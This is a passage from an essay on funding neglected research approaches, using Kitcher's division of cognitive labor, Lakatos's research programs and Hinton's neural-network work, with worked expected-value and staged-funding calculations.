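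In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed why it can help for some scientists to work on a less promising method. He imagined scientists choosing between two methods of solving the same problem. Each person added to a method helps less than the one before, so the last few may do more good on the less promising one. But if every scientist picks the method most likely to succeed, nobody tries the other.

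This version uses 100 researchers and made-up numbers. The two approaches succeed independently, and if one succeeds, each person working on it is equally likely to get the credit.

| Researchers on neglected approach | Leading approach succeeds | Neglected approach succeeds | At least one succeeds | Credit per person, leading | Credit per person, neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0.60% | None |
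| 5 | 59.5% | 4% | 61.1% | 0.63% | 0.80% |
| 10 | 59% | 6% | 61.5% | 0.66% | 0.60% |

The field does best in the last row, although the ten people on the neglected approach have a 94% chance of failing. Kitcher made the surprising point that ambition can help. When five people work on the neglected approach, a researcher who wants credit has a reason to join them, because there is less competition. When ten do, someone has a reason to leave, so ambition alone would leave slightly too few people on it. A few people who overrate their own idea could make up the difference.

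This is a good defense of people like Hinton, Lenat and Hawkins, and it holds even if all of them misjudged their chances. But it works only for a small minority of researchers. Putting ten people on each of 20 neglected approaches would take 200 researchers before anyone worked on the leading one.

Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge which minorities are making progress. In his account, a research program has a hard core of beliefs that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He called a program progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

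From 2009 to 2012, neural network research was clearly progressive, because its supporters kept predicting success on new tasks and getting it. Capsule research looks closer to degenerating. Hinton's group changed the training method and then the architecture, and GLOM was a proposal without results. EquiCaps recently succeeded at predicting rotation, which counts in capsules' favor because coping with new viewpoints was their original promise.

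Lakatos thought people could reasonably stay with a degenerating program if they were honest about how badly it was going, but that funders could also reasonably refuse to pay for it. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that the test is useless without a time limit, because a degenerating program may recover later. Hinton's repeated requests for another six months show how hard it is to set such a limit.

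### A 2% chance worth paying for

Politicians also draw lessons from Hinton's persistence. In 2017 Ontario's research minister, Reza Moridi, told the province's legislature that Hinton had kept receiving government support when most people thought his ideas were crazy. According to the University of Toronto, he saw "something to learn" in funding research before its "eureka moments". He may be right, but one successful grant is not enough evidence to show it.

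A neglected approach can be worth funding even at very poor odds. Suppose it has a 2% chance of working, success would be worth $1 billion to society, and a full test costs $10 million. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million, twice the cost. A forecaster should still say the project will almost certainly fail. A funder who found and backed 50 independent projects like this would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

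Paying in stages is better still. For example, a $1 million pilot might succeed 80% of the time if the approach works and 10% of the time if it does not. The funder would spend the other $9 million only if the pilot succeeded.

- The pilot succeeds with probability 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.4%.
- The expected cost is $1 million + 0.114 × $9 million, or about $2 million.
- The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $16 million.

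The expected gain rises from $10 million to about $14 million, with a fifth of the spending. The chance that the approach works is 14% after a successful pilot and about 0.45% after a failed one, which is too low to justify another $9 million. Agreeing beforehand to stop after a failed pilot would keep a persuasive researcher from repeatedly asking for six more months.

Choosing projects by majority vote would defeat the purpose of looking for neglected ideas. In *The “Outside the Box” Box*, Yudkowsky praises a venture capital firm in which any two partners could approve an investment of up to $1.5 million. Suppose ten partners judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of liking a good but strange idea. At least two will like it 62% of the time, while a majority will like it less than 1% of the time. The two-partner rule also approves more bad ideas than a majority vote would, about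 9% of them if each partner has a 5% chance of liking a bad idea.

A staged plan depends on a pilot that good ideas are more likely to pass than bad ones. When Hinton arrived at Edinburgh, the computer he used had 64 kilobytes of memory, shared by about 40 researchers. A good theory of neural networks and a hopeless one would probably both have failed a six-month test on that machine, so failure would have been weak evidence against either. A funder in 1972 would have done better to pay one or two people to keep working on the idea and repeat the test when computers improved.
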